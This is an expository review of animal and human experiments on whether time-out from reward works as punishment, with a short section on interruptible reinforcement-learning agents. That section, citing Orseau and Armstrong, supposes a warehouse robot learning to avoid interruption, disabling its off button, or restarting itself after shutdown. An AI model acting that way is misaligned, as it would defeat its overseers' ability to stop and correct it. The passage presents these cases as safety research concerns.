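# Does interruption act as punishment? Evidence from time-out, and what it implies for learning agents

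## Time-out, punishment and the terms used for learning agents

Time-out is a signalled period without access to reward that usually follows a particular act. It may be a few minutes on a chair away from the toys for a child, or a few seconds of darkness for a laboratory pigeon. Behavior analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change what animals and people do, have worked with time-out since the 1950s. They call it "time-out from positive reinforcement" in full, where "reinforcement" roughly means reward, and they call the ordinary situation it interrupts "time-in". A time-out inflicts no pain; activity stops for a while and then resumes as before. Researchers have found it hard to settle by experiment whether such a pause can work as punishment, and whether animals and people learn to prevent or escape it.

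In 1977 Branch, Nicholson and Dworkin tested time-out on pigeons that were pecking a lit disc, the key, for food. Food became available at unpredictable times, about once a minute on average. Hall (2015) describes what they did next in *Variable-Interval and Variable-Ratio Schedules of Punishment by Timeout from Positive Reinforcement*. About every third peck now turned off the key light and the chamber light for 20 seconds, and no peck brought food until the lights came back on. Pecking fell by about 35 to 50 percent. The experimenters then gave the birds dark periods at similar times regardless of whether they had pecked, and pecking did not fall. So it mattered that the pecks turned out the lights, and the loss of feeding time does not by itself explain the drop. This result was a by-product of an experiment on how a sedative affects behavior under time-out and under shock.

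The same question arises for machines that learn from reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the human operator shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the trip earns 0. Ignoring the walk out, which earns nothing either way, carrying is now worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore has reason to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to discourage it from going out. Orseau and Armstrong also worry that a robot that expects reward from what it is doing may learn to disable the button that stops it.

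Interruption is the broader term for both cases. An overseer interrupts an agent by stopping or overriding it while it is active, either briefly or permanently. The overseer is any person or system that can do this, such as an experimenter's timer or a warehouse operator.

### Punishment as an effect

In behavior analysis, punishment is any consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent, whether or not it is painful or intended to punish. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, an article on criticisms of therapies based on applied behavior analysis, gives the example of a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passerby call this inconsiderate. If the driver then parks that way less often, the remark was presumably a punisher. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* points out that even a kiss could be a punisher if it reduced the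 behavior it followed.

So calling a time-out punishment does not make it one. Hall describes two pigeon experiments in which darkness did not act as punishment. In Ferster's 1953 experiment, a timer allowed a peck to produce 60 seconds of darkness about once a minute, and the birds pecked as much as before. Lattal ran a similar experiment in 1984 with 20-second dark periods, and pecking increased whether or not the darkness depended on a peck. Dark periods of the same length cut pecking by a third or more in the 1977 experiment. One obvious difference is frequency, because about every third peck turned off the lights in the 1977 experiment.

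Scientists in other fields often use the word "punishment" more loosely. In *Plasticity in D1-Like Receptor Expression*, a study of pigeon brains, a peck at the wrong key "caused punishment by a 10 s time-out period" with all lights off. Here the word describes what the experimenters did. Pecks at the right key brought food, so the birds might have learned the task just as well without the darkness.

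Behavior analysts have not always agreed on how to define punishment. Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto distinguish procedural definitions, on which punishment is the operation of adding something unpleasant or removing something rewarding after an act, from functional ones, which also require the act to decline. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, defined punishment procedurally, as an operation that makes an aversive stimulus depend on a response. The functional definition, which goes back to a 1966 chapter by Azrin and Holz, has the drawback that one learns only afterwards whether an event was a punisher. But if removing reward after an act counts as punishment whatever happens next, time-out is punishment by definition, and experiments cannot test whether it is.

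### Extinction, response cost and shock

Time-out resembles extinction, the decline of an act that no longer brings its reward. If an experimenter disconnects the food tray from the key, a pigeon's rate of pecking falls back to its original level or even lower, according to *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. A time-out, by contrast, only removes the opportunity to earn the reward for a while, and afterwards the key works as it did before.

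To find out whether a time-out punishes pecking, one has to count pecks during time-in. Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, describes nine pigeons that had learned to peck at a yellow triangle for occasional food. When a red triangle replaced it and pecks no longer brought food, pecking dropped sharply and hardly recovered in a quarter of an hour. When the yellow triangle returned, still without food, rapid pecking began at once. The red triangle had suppressed pecking without extinguishing it. Darkness can do the same, so a pigeon that does not peck in the dark has not necessarily learned to peck less.

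Response cost is the loss of rewards already earned, as when a driver pays a fine or a child hands back tokens. Time-out leaves those rewards in place but prevents the subject from earning more. Shock differs more plainly because it adds a painful event, which hurts even an animal that has no food to lose. Time-out works only by interrupting a "time-in", a period when something rewarding was going on. This dependence on the surroundings causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the experiments.

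### Three tests of an interruption

A stricter definition of punishment than the functional one is based on the event itself. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, defined a punishment as a noxious stimulus, one that the subject would reject in favor of no stimulus and whose ending or omission will support the learning of new responses. Solomon illustrated this with the example of rats in a six-foot alley with an electrified floor.

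If the shock begins when the gate of the start box lifts and lasts until the rat reaches a safe box at the far end, the rat soon learns to run. This is escape, behavior maintained because it ends an event already under way. If the experimenter waits five seconds after lifting the gate before switching on the shock, the rat usually learns to run fast enough to never feel it. This is avoidance, behavior maintained because it prevents or postpones an event. In both cases running is strengthened because it removes or prevents something, which behavior analysts call negative reinforcement. Many people confuse the term with punishment, which weakens behavior. For the punishment procedure, Solomon took a rat that already ran to the far box for food, put shock in the alley and the box, and removed the food. The rat stopped running. But its running would presumably have slowed even without shock,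 because the food was gone. Time-out often raises the same confusion between an unpleasant event and a missing reward.

Put to an interruption, these procedures give three tests:

- The punishment test: does the act that brings the interruption become less frequent during time-in?
- The avoidance test: will the subject do something else to prevent or postpone the interruption?
- The escape test: will it do something to end an interruption that has already begun?

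In the warehouse robot example, staying indoors is relevant to the punishment test, and disabling the button is relevant to the avoidance test. A robot that found a way to restart itself after a shutdown would pass the escape test. Similarly, according to *Avian Emotions*, pigeons will learn to peck a key when the only result is to switch off a signal that predicts no reward.

An event that passes one test may fail another, or the other test may never have been run. Church (1963) complained that very few experimenters who defined a noxious stimulus as one that animals learn to escape had checked whether this was true of their own punishers. Church's example was a shock lasting less than a tenth of a second, which Azrin had used to punish pecking. A pigeon can hardly learn to escape something so brief. The difference between tests also matters in practice for time-out. A teacher may be content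 if the shouting stops, but the child may instead have learned to avoid time-out by hiding the shouting or keeping away from the teacher.

### Two schedules of reward

In most of these experiments only some responses are rewarded, and the rule that decides which ones is called the schedule. On a fixed-ratio schedule, reward comes after a set number of responses. On "FR 100", in Ferster and Skinner's notation, the hundredth peck since the last food delivery produces food. Pigeons will keep responding at surprisingly high ratios. When Ferster and Skinner adjusted the ratio automatically to three birds' performance, the birds kept pecking without prolonged pauses at up to about 445, 600 and 650 pecks per delivery. Above a bird's limit the ratio "strains", and the bird begins to take long pauses.

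On a variable-interval schedule, a timer makes a reward available after an unpredictable interval, and the first response after that collects it. One of Skinner's schedules had intervals from almost zero to about two minutes, averaging one minute. Because the bird cannot tell when the next food is due, it pecks at a fairly even rate, which makes changes in the rate easy to see.

The schedule used during time-in affects how much food a bird loses by pecking more slowly and how much it loses to a time-out. On a fixed ratio, a bird that pecks half as fast gets half as much food. On a variable interval, food depends mainly on elapsed time, so a somewhat slower bird loses very little. A time-out holds up the count on a ratio schedule, but on an interval schedule the food timer may keep running in the dark, in which case food can be available when the lights return. Experimenters can schedule the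 time-outs too, as in the 1977 experiment, where darkness followed about every third peck.

### From the pigeon laboratory to the classroom

Histories of time-out tend to start with Skinner's experiments on matching colors. A pigeon pecked a middle key lit red or green, which lit two side keys, and then had to peck the side key of the same color. In *Timeout from Reinforcement*, an essay on why time-out works, Hackenberg and Defulio (2007) trace the procedure to this task, where they describe it as a consequence for incorrect responses. The word "time-out" does not appear in Skinner's text. In the version with occasional food, a peck at either side key, right or wrong, darkened both until the bird pecked the middle key again, so the darkening was as much a way of starting the next trial as a penalty for errors.

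Ferster and Skinner's glossary defines time-out as a time during which the animal "characteristically does not engage in the behavior being studied". Later writers credit them with a slightly different definition, a signalled period of extinction. For pigeons, Ferster and Skinner found it convenient to turn off all the lights; for rats, they suggested a signal that the animal had already learned about. They used time-outs as probes, as markers in a series of events, and to clear away the effects of earlier behavior, but did not list punishment as a use. Time-out was introduced largely as an experimental tool, and researchers needed separate experiments to test whether animals disliked it.

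Leitenberg (1965) reviewed these studies in *Is time-out from positive reinforcement an aversive event?* Time-out is aversive if animals will work to get rid of it or will do less of what leads to it. According to Hackenberg and Defulio's summary, Leitenberg found the evidence sometimes conflicting and hard to interpret, concluded that time-outs can be aversive under at least some circumstances, and called for research to establish which ones.

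Leitenberg also saw that the evidence was hard to interpret because a time-out usually reduces the reward a subject can earn, and a drop in behavior may be due to that reduction rather than the time-out itself. Hall illustrates this with a 1963 experiment in which two people could earn reward by either of two responses, only one of which led to time-outs. Both people stopped making that response entirely. They may have disliked the time-outs, but they would also have earned less by continuing, and the result alone does not show which reason mattered.

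The research program that Leitenberg asked for never fully came about. Laboratory interest in all kinds of unpleasant consequences declined, while from the mid-1970s time-out spread through clinics, classrooms and homes until it became, in Hackenberg and Defulio's judgment, the most widely used behavioral technique in applied settings. It appealed partly because it seemed a more ethical way to reduce bad behavior than slapping. Most of the newer studies showed that time-out worked on another problem or in another setting, often combined with other treatments, but they were seldom designed to show why it worked.

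### Terms for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that score what it does. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. Learning changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones given less weight. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the next three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If an interruption removes the middle reward, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Since the return is not known in advance, many agents keep a value estimate, a running guess at the return to expect from a given action in a given situation. In the warehouse, rainy days lower the value estimate for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong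 look for learning rules that prevent this, so that the agent ends up with the same policy as if interruptions would never happen again. They call this property safe interruptibility.

Nothing in that arithmetic corresponds to pain. An interruption changes what such an agent learns only through the rewards it receives or misses afterward. Whether interruption affects pigeons and children in any other way is an open question.

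The experiments have led to three answers about whether time-out is punishment. The first is that time-out is aversive in itself, and that animals and people will give up rewarded acts to avoid it. The second is that time-out has no effect of its own, and that any apparent effect comes from lost or delayed reward. The third is that the effect depends on the time-in, so the same few minutes can punish a child taken away from a game but reward a child taken away from a hard lesson.

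## The case that time-out is an aversive event

Electric shock is the standard unpleasant event in animal laboratories. Animals do less of what brings it, and they learn to prevent it. Researchers who consider time-out aversive argue that it has the same effects when experimenters arrange it in the same way, so any grounds for calling shock aversive also apply to time-out. In the dissertation *Avoidance of Timeout from Response-Independent Schedules of Food or Sucrose Water*, Holtyn (2012) studied rats that pressed a lever to postpone time-outs, and concluded that most of the research supports this comparison.

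Leitenberg objected in 1965 that changes in the available reward may explain the results, and this objection applies to much of that research. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which an animal loses food by withholding responses.

### Rats that lost milk by waiting

In 1968 Kaufman and Baron published such an experiment. Rats pressed a lever in a repeating cycle of three presses. The first two presses each produced sweetened condensed milk. The third produced nothing in the baseline condition and a time-out in the punishment conditions. During the time-out, a tone replaced the chamber's usual white noise.

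Kaufman and Baron measured how long rats waited before each press. Holtyn describes one of their experiments, with three rats, in which most baseline presses came less than 4 seconds apart. When the third press brought a time-out, the rats still pressed promptly for their second milk but hesitated before the third press. Their average waits before that press were 4, 8 and 8 seconds with 10-second time-outs, and 62, 26 and 29 seconds with 120-second time-outs. The rats had the 120-second time-outs first, so the longer waits were not simply the result of more experience with time-out.

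The design matters because the rats gained nothing by waiting. They could reach the next milk only by making the third press and sitting through the time-out. With 120-second time-outs, a rat that pressed without hesitating would get two milks about every two minutes, or 60 an hour. A rat that waited 62 seconds each time would get about 40. On a variable-interval schedule, waiting would have lost the rats little milk.

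Kaufman and Baron also found that time-out suppressed hungrier rats less. This makes sense if the rats were weighing an unpleasant event against the milk they lost by waiting, although one might also expect a hungrier rat to mind a pause in feeding more. The suppression disappeared when the punished press brought milk as well as a time-out, so one serving of milk was enough to offset whatever effect the time-out had.

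### Delay of the next reward

Kaufman and Baron offered another explanation, which does not require time-out to be unpleasant. In the baseline condition, the third press earned nothing directly, but it started a new cycle in which the next press brought milk within seconds. The rats presumably kept making the third press because milk followed so soon. A 120-second time-out delayed the milk by at least two minutes. Delayed rewards generally maintain behavior less well than immediate ones, so the delay may have been why the rats pressed slowly. Hall also judges that the experiment left this possibility open.

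The delay explanation fits the other findings too. Longer time-outs mean longer delays, so they should produce longer waits. A rat that gets milk immediately for the third press has a good reason to make that press, whatever follows. The 1977 pigeon experiment, in which darkness reduced pecking only when the pecks caused it, does not rule out the delay explanation, because a peck that turned out the lights also put at least 20 seconds between that peck and the next food.

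An experiment with rhesus monkeys is harder to explain by delay. Nader and Morgan (2001), whose work Holtyn summarizes, let monkeys press a lever for cocaine injections, which were delivered on the first press after each five-minute interval. In some parts of the session, presses also produced time-outs of 10, 30 or 60 seconds at unpredictable times, about two a minute at most. The five-minute timer kept running during the time-outs, so a time-out early in the interval did not delay the next injection. Even so, the monkeys took less cocaine in 65 percent of the 48 combinations of dose and time-out length. Delay would give them little reason to avoid pressing early in the interval, though a time-out near the end could still delay an injection.

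Toegel, Holtyn and colleagues (2022), in *The aversiveness of timeout from response‐dependent and response‐independent food deliveries*, tried to separate the effects of a time-out's components in experiments with rats. A time-out changes the lights or sounds, prevents responding, breaks the link between response and food, disrupts the food schedule and usually reduces the total amount of food. They concluded that time-outs punish behavior because they are signalled periods in which an ongoing schedule of reward is suspended. On this view, neither the change in lights nor the smaller total of food is enough by itself. The effect of delay is harder to isolate, because suspending a schedule nearly always postpones the next reward.

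### Choice, frequency and length

Suppression can be complete when the subject has another way to earn the same reward. The two psychiatric patients who abandoned the punished response in Holz, Azrin and Ayllon's 1963 experiment had an unpunished alternative. Kaufman and Baron's rats had no alternative, and they hesitated but continued. If two responses earn the same reward and only one leads to interruptions, even a slight dislike of interruption is a reason to switch completely, so the difference does not mean that the patients disliked time-out more than the rats did.

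In 1968 Thomas gave three pigeons a similar choice between two sources of food, each on a variable-interval schedule averaging three minutes. At one source, every fiftieth peck also produced a time-out, and later every twenty-fifth, tenth and finally second peck did. The three birds pecked at that source 8, 20 and 37 times a minute when every twenty-fifth peck produced a time-out, and 5, 12 and 8 times a minute when every second peck did. Thomas argued that this was a direct effect of the time-outs, because the two sources continued to deliver food at comparable rates. Hall accepts the argument but points out that it leaves out the time spent in time-out. With that time included, the birds were getting food at a lower overall rate, which could also have reduced their pecking.

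In 1973, Clark and colleagues also found that more frequent time-outs worked better when they treated an eight-year-old girl's disruptive behavior. A time-out after every disruptive act brought the behavior close to zero, and a time-out after every third act on average did about as well. The behavior was slightly more common with a time-out after every fourth act, and it returned to roughly its original level with one after every eighth. In 1990, however, Dunn found that time-outs reduced pigeons' pecking at one of two keys by 6 to 42 percent, but more frequent time-outs did not reliably reduce it further. Dunn scheduled the time-outs by a timer, whereas Thomas and Clark scheduled them by the number of acts. With a timer, how often an animal is interrupted depends less on how much it does.

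If time-out is aversive, longer time-outs should also suppress behavior more. They did in Kaufman and Baron's rats, and in three rats that Flory and Lickfett studied in 1974. Rats that receive food at intervals often drink very large amounts of water in between. In Flory and Lickfett's experiment, each lick at the drinking tube started a time-out, which withdrew the food lever and suspended the food schedule. The rats averaged 0.37 licks a minute with 10-second time-outs and 0.08 with 80-second time-outs. But these rats got their food sooner by not drinking, so Leitenberg's objection fully applies to them.

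Other experiments found no consistent effect of length. In the cocaine experiment, longer time-outs did not consistently suppress self-administration more than shorter ones. In 1969 Kramer and Rilling rewarded pigeons only for pecks that came more than 20 seconds after the previous peck, and followed early pecks with time-outs of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. A smaller share of every bird's pecks came early, but the three lengths had much the same effect. Even 5 seconds may have been enough to mark an early peck as a mistake. The birds also earned more food by waiting, so they had a reason to improve whether or not they disliked the time-outs.

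### Working to postpone a time-out

An animal in a punishment experiment may respond less for many reasons, whereas in an avoidance experiment it has to do something extra to prevent the time-out. Ferster reported avoidance of time-out in 1958, and in 1966 Baron and Kaufman found that people also responded to avoid time-outs from earning money.

Thomas (1965), in *Discriminated Time-Out Avoidance in Pigeons*, gave two pigeons two things to do at once. Pecks at one key produced food after an unpredictable number of pecks, 140 on average. A time-out was due every 60 seconds, and a peck at another key postponed it for a further 60 seconds. Changes of color told the birds how much time was left. Thomas varied the length of the time-outs, and Holtyn gives the average rates of avoidance:

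| Length of time-out | Avoidance pecks per minute |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.7 |
| 2 minutes | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 3.2 |
| 15 minutes | 0.9 |

One well-timed peck a minute would have prevented every time-out. The birds exceeded that rate with the three shorter time-outs but fell slightly below it with 15-minute time-outs, so some of those must have begun. Longer time-outs therefore motivated more pecking only up to a point. Thomas also gave the birds chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, which increased their avoidance pecks and decreased their pecks for food. This suggests that the birds did not peck to avoid time-outs just because they were generally ready to peck.

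Holtyn gave sixteen rats free food pellets or sugar water, on average between twice a minute and once every eight minutes, and a 30-second time-out began whenever a rat went 30 seconds without pressing a lever. Two presses a minute, properly spaced, would have kept the food schedule running without a break. When pellets came twice a minute, one rat pressed between 55 and 60 times a minute for the whole hour. When they came once every eight minutes, the same rat pressed about five times a minute for the first ten minutes and had almost stopped by the end. Across the rats, more frequent food generally led to more avoidance. In preliminary training, the rats that received sugar water learned to avoid time-outs, but they had not done so when the reward was plain water.

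These rats worked to keep something they wanted, as the aversive view predicts, but their pressing also preserved their food supply. During a 30-second time-out, a rat missed one delivery on average when food came twice a minute, and only about a sixteenth of a delivery when food came once every eight minutes. It is therefore hard to tell whether the rats disliked the time-outs more when food was plentiful or just had more food to save. Pietras and Hackenberg addressed this problem in 2000 with pigeons that postponed time-outs even though doing so brought them no more food overall.

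### What the warning signals did

An animal may avoid time-out because the signals that precede it have become unpleasant. The signals may also help the animal respond when a response will be most effective. Defulio and Hackenberg (2007), in *Discriminated Timeout Avoidance in Pigeons*, designed two experiments to find out what the signals contribute.

Their pigeons could peck one key for food, which became available at unpredictable times, and another key to postpone the next time-out. Each postponement peck restarted an interval of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, depending on the condition, and a time-out followed if the interval ran out. The interval had three equal parts, each with its own signal on the food key. The birds pecked for food mostly during the first part, which was farthest from time-out, and postponed mostly during the other two.

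Holtyn explains that the birds could wait this way even if they strongly minded the approaching time-out, because a late peck postpones it by more than an early one. Suppose that each peck resets the interval to 30 seconds. A peck 1 second into the interval moves the time-out from 29 seconds away to 30, a gain of 1 second. A peck 29 seconds in moves it from 1 second away to 30, a gain of 29 seconds. A bird that waits until the last part of the interval therefore prevents the same number of time-outs with fewer pecks and has more time left to earn food.

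In their second experiment, Defulio and Hackenberg made postponement pecks less effective or useless during some of the signals. The birds typically shifted their pecks to the signals during which pecking worked better. We would not expect so close a match if they had been pecking mainly to get rid of an unpleasant signal. When the experimenters removed the signals, postponement fell markedly, and it recovered when the signals returned. Defulio and Hackenberg concluded that the signals mainly indicated when pecking was most effective. They found the same pattern in experiments on shock avoidance and took this as further evidence that time-out is aversive.

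The birds postponed time-out less without the signals, which shows how much they relied on the clock. Sidman showed in 1953 that animals can learn to avoid brief shocks with no external warning. But a pigeon without the clock has to judge the interval while pecking for food, so it may postpone less because it misjudges the time, even if it still minds the time-out.

The length of the time-out again made little consistent difference. When each peck postponed the time-out by 15 seconds, one pigeon postponed 4.4 times a minute with time-outs of 15 or 30 seconds, 5.2 times with time-outs of 75 seconds and 3.6 times with time-outs of 150 seconds. Four well-spaced pecks a minute were enough to prevent every time-out, so the bird was already pecking at close to the necessary rate when the time-outs were short. It had little to gain from pecking more, and a bird that avoids nearly every time-out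 rarely experiences how long they last. Some pigeons postponed less reliably when the time-out was ten times as long as the postponement from each peck, much as Thomas's birds did when it was fifteen times as long. If longer time-outs were simply worse, these birds should have postponed them more reliably.

### Direct comparisons with shock

McMillan (1967), in *A comparison of the punishing effects of response-produced shock*, tested shock and time-out as punishers in squirrel monkeys. The two suppressed responding to about the same degree. Both became less effective when McMillan punished only some responses or gave the monkeys pentobarbital, a sedative. However, responding recovered more from shock than from time-out during a session. Shock also sometimes suppressed responding in the period after punishment, and time-out did so less often. McMillan considered the similarities more striking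 than the differences.

The equal suppression is the least informative of these similarities, since it depends on the strength of shock and the length of time-out that McMillan happened to choose. Intermittent use and a sedative each changed the effects of both punishers in the same way, which is better evidence of a common process, but the sedative result has not held up well. When Branch, Nicholson and Dworkin gave pentobarbital to pigeons in 1977, its effect depended on whether the punisher was time-out or shock.

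Avoidance of time-out resembles avoidance of shock in other ways. Animals respond less often to avoid either event when each response postpones it for longer. Both events may also have less effect with repetition. Animals that stop responding because of shock sometimes return to their earlier rate while the shocks continue, and when Holtyn returned rats to the condition with food twice a minute, 11 of 15 avoided time-out less than they had at first. Shocks below about one milliampere do not maintain avoidance, and raising the current above that level does not increase it, but Holtyn found that avoidance of time-out rose gradually with the rate of food. Holtyn suggests that it might level off at higher rates of food than those tested.

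The clearest conflict with the shock comparison is in Leitenberg (1966), *Conditioned acceleration and conditioned suppression in pigeons*, published a year before McMillan's paper. Leitenberg signalled various events to pigeons that were pecking for food on a variable-interval schedule. A signal for shock slowed their pecking, as it usually does, but a signal for time-out sped it up. The results were the same whether or not the event depended on the birds' pecks.

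The birds may have pecked faster to collect food before the interruption. Faster pecking brings little extra food on a variable-interval schedule, but if food is already available, a prompt peck collects it before the lights go out. A bird could behave this way whether or not it disliked the time-out itself. A bird expecting shock has no such reason to hurry, and fear may interfere with its pecking.

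An event may be aversive even if a signal for it does not slow behavior. Leitenberg's experiment included loud noise and a loud tone as aversive events, and signals for these did not change pecking. The effect of a signal may also depend on the reward schedule. Ferster reported in 1960 that a signal of coming time-out suppressed responding on a schedule that rewarded animals only for responding slowly. On that schedule, an animal that speeds up loses food, so it has no reason to rush before the time-out begins.

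## The case that only the lost reward matters

Leitenberg's objection leads to a simpler account of time-out, in which only the reward matters. A rat that presses a lever to postpone a time-out also keeps its food coming, and hungry rats will press levers for food. If the food explains the pressing, there is no reason to suppose that the rat also dislikes the time-out. Holtyn cites Leitenberg for the rule that researchers should explain the effects of time-out by the reward an animal gains or loses, unless its behavior brings it no extra reward.

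People who hold this view accept that animals avoid time-outs, but they think the lost reward is the only reason. The reason is hard to isolate because a time-out consists largely of missing reward.

### Adding good things and removing bad ones

The counterpart of negative reinforcement is positive reinforcement, in which an act becomes more frequent because it produces something. Michael (1975), in *Positive and Negative Reinforcement, a Distinction That Is No Longer Necessary*, argued for giving up the distinction. According to Michael, an act is strengthened by a change from one situation to another, and a full description has to cover both. Whether we call the change an addition or a removal often makes no difference to what the animal does.

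Baron and Galizio returned to the question in 2005 in *Positive and Negative Reinforcement*. One of their examples is a rat in a cold chamber that presses a lever to turn on a heat lamp. The pressing looks the same whether we say the rat is gaining warmth or getting rid of cold. Time-out is similar, because a pigeon that delays the dark period by 30 seconds also extends the period with food by the same amount.

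This argument does not favor the lost-reward view, because if the two descriptions are equivalent, it is no more correct to say that the pigeon works for food time than that it works to avoid time-out. Experiments might still show whether time-out affects behavior in any way beyond changing how much reward the animal gets and when.

### What avoidance earns

In most avoidance experiments the animal's responses change both the number of time-outs and the amount of food. D'Andrea's 1971 experiment shows how large the change in food can be. Rats received free food either once or twice a minute on average. A one-minute time-out came every 15 seconds unless the rat pressed a lever, which postponed it by 7.5, 15 or 45 seconds depending on the condition.

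A rat that never pressed would have had 15 seconds of time-in for every 60 seconds of time-out, or 12 minutes of time-in per hour. At two food deliveries a minute, it would have received about 24 an hour, while a rat that prevented every time-out would have received about 120. At one delivery a minute, they would have received about 12 and 60. Preventing every time-out therefore gained about 96 extra deliveries an hour on the richer schedule and 48 on the leaner one. The rats pressed more on the richer schedule, but as with Holtyn's rats, this may only be because they had more food to lose.

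Galbicka and Branch (1983), in *Stimulus-food relations and free-operant postponement of timeout from response-independent food presentation*, controlled for a different problem. Pigeons tend to peck at a lit key that signals food even when pecking does nothing, so a bird may seem to be avoiding time-out when it is only responding to the light. After a period in which pecks postponed time-outs, Galbicka and Branch gave the birds time-outs at the same times as before, regardless of what they did. Pecking declined, so the birds had been pecking at least partly because it worked. However, a peck that delayed the time-out also extended the food period, and the control could not separate the two effects. Galbicka and Branch also concluded that pecks prompted by the food signal could substantially alter the results.

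In *Conjoint schedules of timeout deletion in pigeons*, Hackenberg (1992) gave four pigeons two keys that produced food on a single schedule. Pecks on the key that a bird initially liked less also cancelled time-outs that were about to begin. Once the bird had come to prefer that key, Hackenberg swapped the keys' consequences. Three of the four birds shifted toward whichever key cancelled time-outs.

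Two of those three did so both when 120 seconds of time-in alternated with 60 seconds of time-out and when 30 seconds of time-in alternated with 150 seconds of time-out. The third did so only in the second arrangement. Cancelling every time-out would have increased the time with food by half in the first arrangement and sixfold in the second, so the third bird responded only where it had much more to gain. But it also spent far more time in time-out there, so the result fits the view that time-out is aversive as well. Hackenberg noted that the birds' behavior resembled time-out avoidance but also had features of behavior that earns reward.

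### Moving a time-out without cancelling it

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a response that changes when a time-out occurs but not the total amount of food. Pietras and Hackenberg (2000) arranged this with pigeons in *Timeout postponement without increased reinforcement frequency*. They adapted Hineline's 1970 method, in which a response delayed a shock without reducing the number of shocks.

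Each trial began with a 5-second period in which the bird could peck a postponement key. A 60-second time-out followed immediately unless the bird pecked, in which case it came 45 seconds later in the same trial. During time-in, pecks on another key produced food about every 20 seconds on average. Postponing a time-out did not reduce the number of time-outs or increase the overall rate of food.

The pigeons consistently pecked the postponement key on a high percentage of trials. When Pietras and Hackenberg made the pecks ineffective, so that the time-out began immediately whatever the bird did, the pigeons pecked the key on a low percentage of trials. This rules out the simplest lost-reward explanation, that birds postpone time-outs to get more food in total. Holtyn counts the experiment among three that show time-out can be aversive when responding does not increase the frequency of reward.

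In Hineline's experiment, a rat that delays a shock gains only the delay. Here, a pigeon that delays a time-out also gets its food earlier, because the 45 seconds of time-in come before the 60-second wait instead of after it.

### How much the earlier food is worth

Discounting gives an estimate of what the earlier food is worth. Suppose a bird weights each delivery by γ = 0.99 for every second of delay, so that food 69 seconds away counts for about half as much as food now. Food about every 20 seconds means 0.05 deliveries per second, or 2.25 deliveries in 45 seconds. If those 45 seconds begin now, their discounted value is

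0.05 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁴⁴) = 0.05 × (1 − γ⁴⁵) / (1 − γ) ≈ 1.82.

If the deliveries begin after a 60-second time-out, each is multiplied by a further γ⁶⁰, about 0.55, and the total falls to about 1.00. Any food that comes later in the trial arrives at the same time in both cases. A bird that cared only about food would therefore gain the equivalent of about 0.82 of a delivery by pecking, without receiving any more food.

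Pigeons appear impatient enough for this to matter. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, one option let pigeons shorten a 12-second wait by half a second with each peck, while the chance of food stayed at one in three. Hungry birds preferred sooner, less likely food to later, more likely food. If pigeons are sensitive to a few seconds in a 12-second wait, they are very unlikely to be indifferent to a full minute.

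The aversive view also depends on discounting. If a time-out is simply unpleasant, a bird that gives equal weight to the present and the future has no reason to delay it by 45 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a 45-second delay reduces the weight of the time-out to about 0.64 of its original value. Both explanations therefore predict the pecking in this experiment if the bird discounts the future.

### When postponement costs food

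The second experiment looks like a harder test for the lost-reward view. A peck still delayed the time-out by 45 seconds, but it could now also lengthen it. Postponed time-outs lasted 60 to 105 seconds, depending on the condition. The birds still postponed the time-out, generally on most trials, even when this greatly reduced their overall rate of food. They therefore seem to have been avoiding something other than the loss of food.

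Discounting may also explain this result, depending on the bird's patience and on how the longer time-out reduces its food. With the 105-second time-out, a bird that always pecks has 45 seconds of food followed by 105 seconds without. A bird that never pecks has 60 seconds of time-out first. If pecking makes the trial longer, the bird that never pecks then has 45 seconds of food and starts the next trial sooner, so pecking cuts the rate of food by 30 percent. If all trials last equally long, the bird that never pecks has 90 seconds of food after its time-out, and pecking cuts the rate by half.

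The table gives the discounted value of all future food in each case, leaving out the 5-second choice period:

| γ per second | Always pecking | Never pecking, if pecks lengthen the trial | Never pecking, if trials have a fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.34 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| 0.995 | 3.82 | 3.65 | 5.09 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 29.1 |

At γ = 0.99, pecking is the better choice in both cases if only food counts, although the bird loses up to half its food in the long run. At 0.995, whether pecking is better depends on the layout of the trial, and at 0.999 the bird should never peck. The last row applies only to a very patient bird, for which food more than eleven minutes away is still worth half as much as food now. The persistent pecking is weaker evidence for a separate aversion than it first appears, because an impatient bird that wanted only food would do the same.

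Holtyn cites these conditions among the experiments in which longer time-outs did not produce more avoidance. Kramer and Rilling's 1969 study of spaced responding raises a similar difficulty for both views. Time-outs of 5, 10 and 20 seconds suppressed early pecks about equally, although a longer time-out should be more unpleasant and also delays food for longer. If the required 20-second wait restarted only after the lights came back on, the next food was at least 25, 30 or 40 seconds away after an early peck.

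Lost reward can partly explain this result. Even without a time-out, an early peck restarted the 20-second wait and so delayed the food. A bird that could time its pecks perfectly would therefore do best never to peck early, whether the time-out lasted 5 seconds or 20. But real birds misjudge the time, and if they had learned in proportion to the food they lost with each mistake, the 20-second time-out should have worked better than the 5-second one. Kramer and Rilling found similar results when the required wait was 30 seconds.

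### When food is available either way

In their third experiment, Pietras and Hackenberg kept the time-out at 60 seconds and varied the length of the postponement from 0 to 45 seconds. The birds kept postponing in every condition where a peck gained them any time. The discounting calculation gives the same pattern. At γ = 0.99, moving 5 seconds of food ahead of the time-out produces a small gain, about 0.11 of a delivery.

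In some conditions, Pietras and Hackenberg tested whether the birds pecked to get to the food, or to the lights associated with food, sooner. In the original procedure, a bird went straight into time-in if it pecked and straight into time-out if it did not. They now delayed the time-out whether or not the bird pecked, and a peck delayed it further. Two of the three birds kept pecking. Pietras and Hackenberg took this to suggest that the birds were responding to the postponement of time-out and not to the more immediate food.

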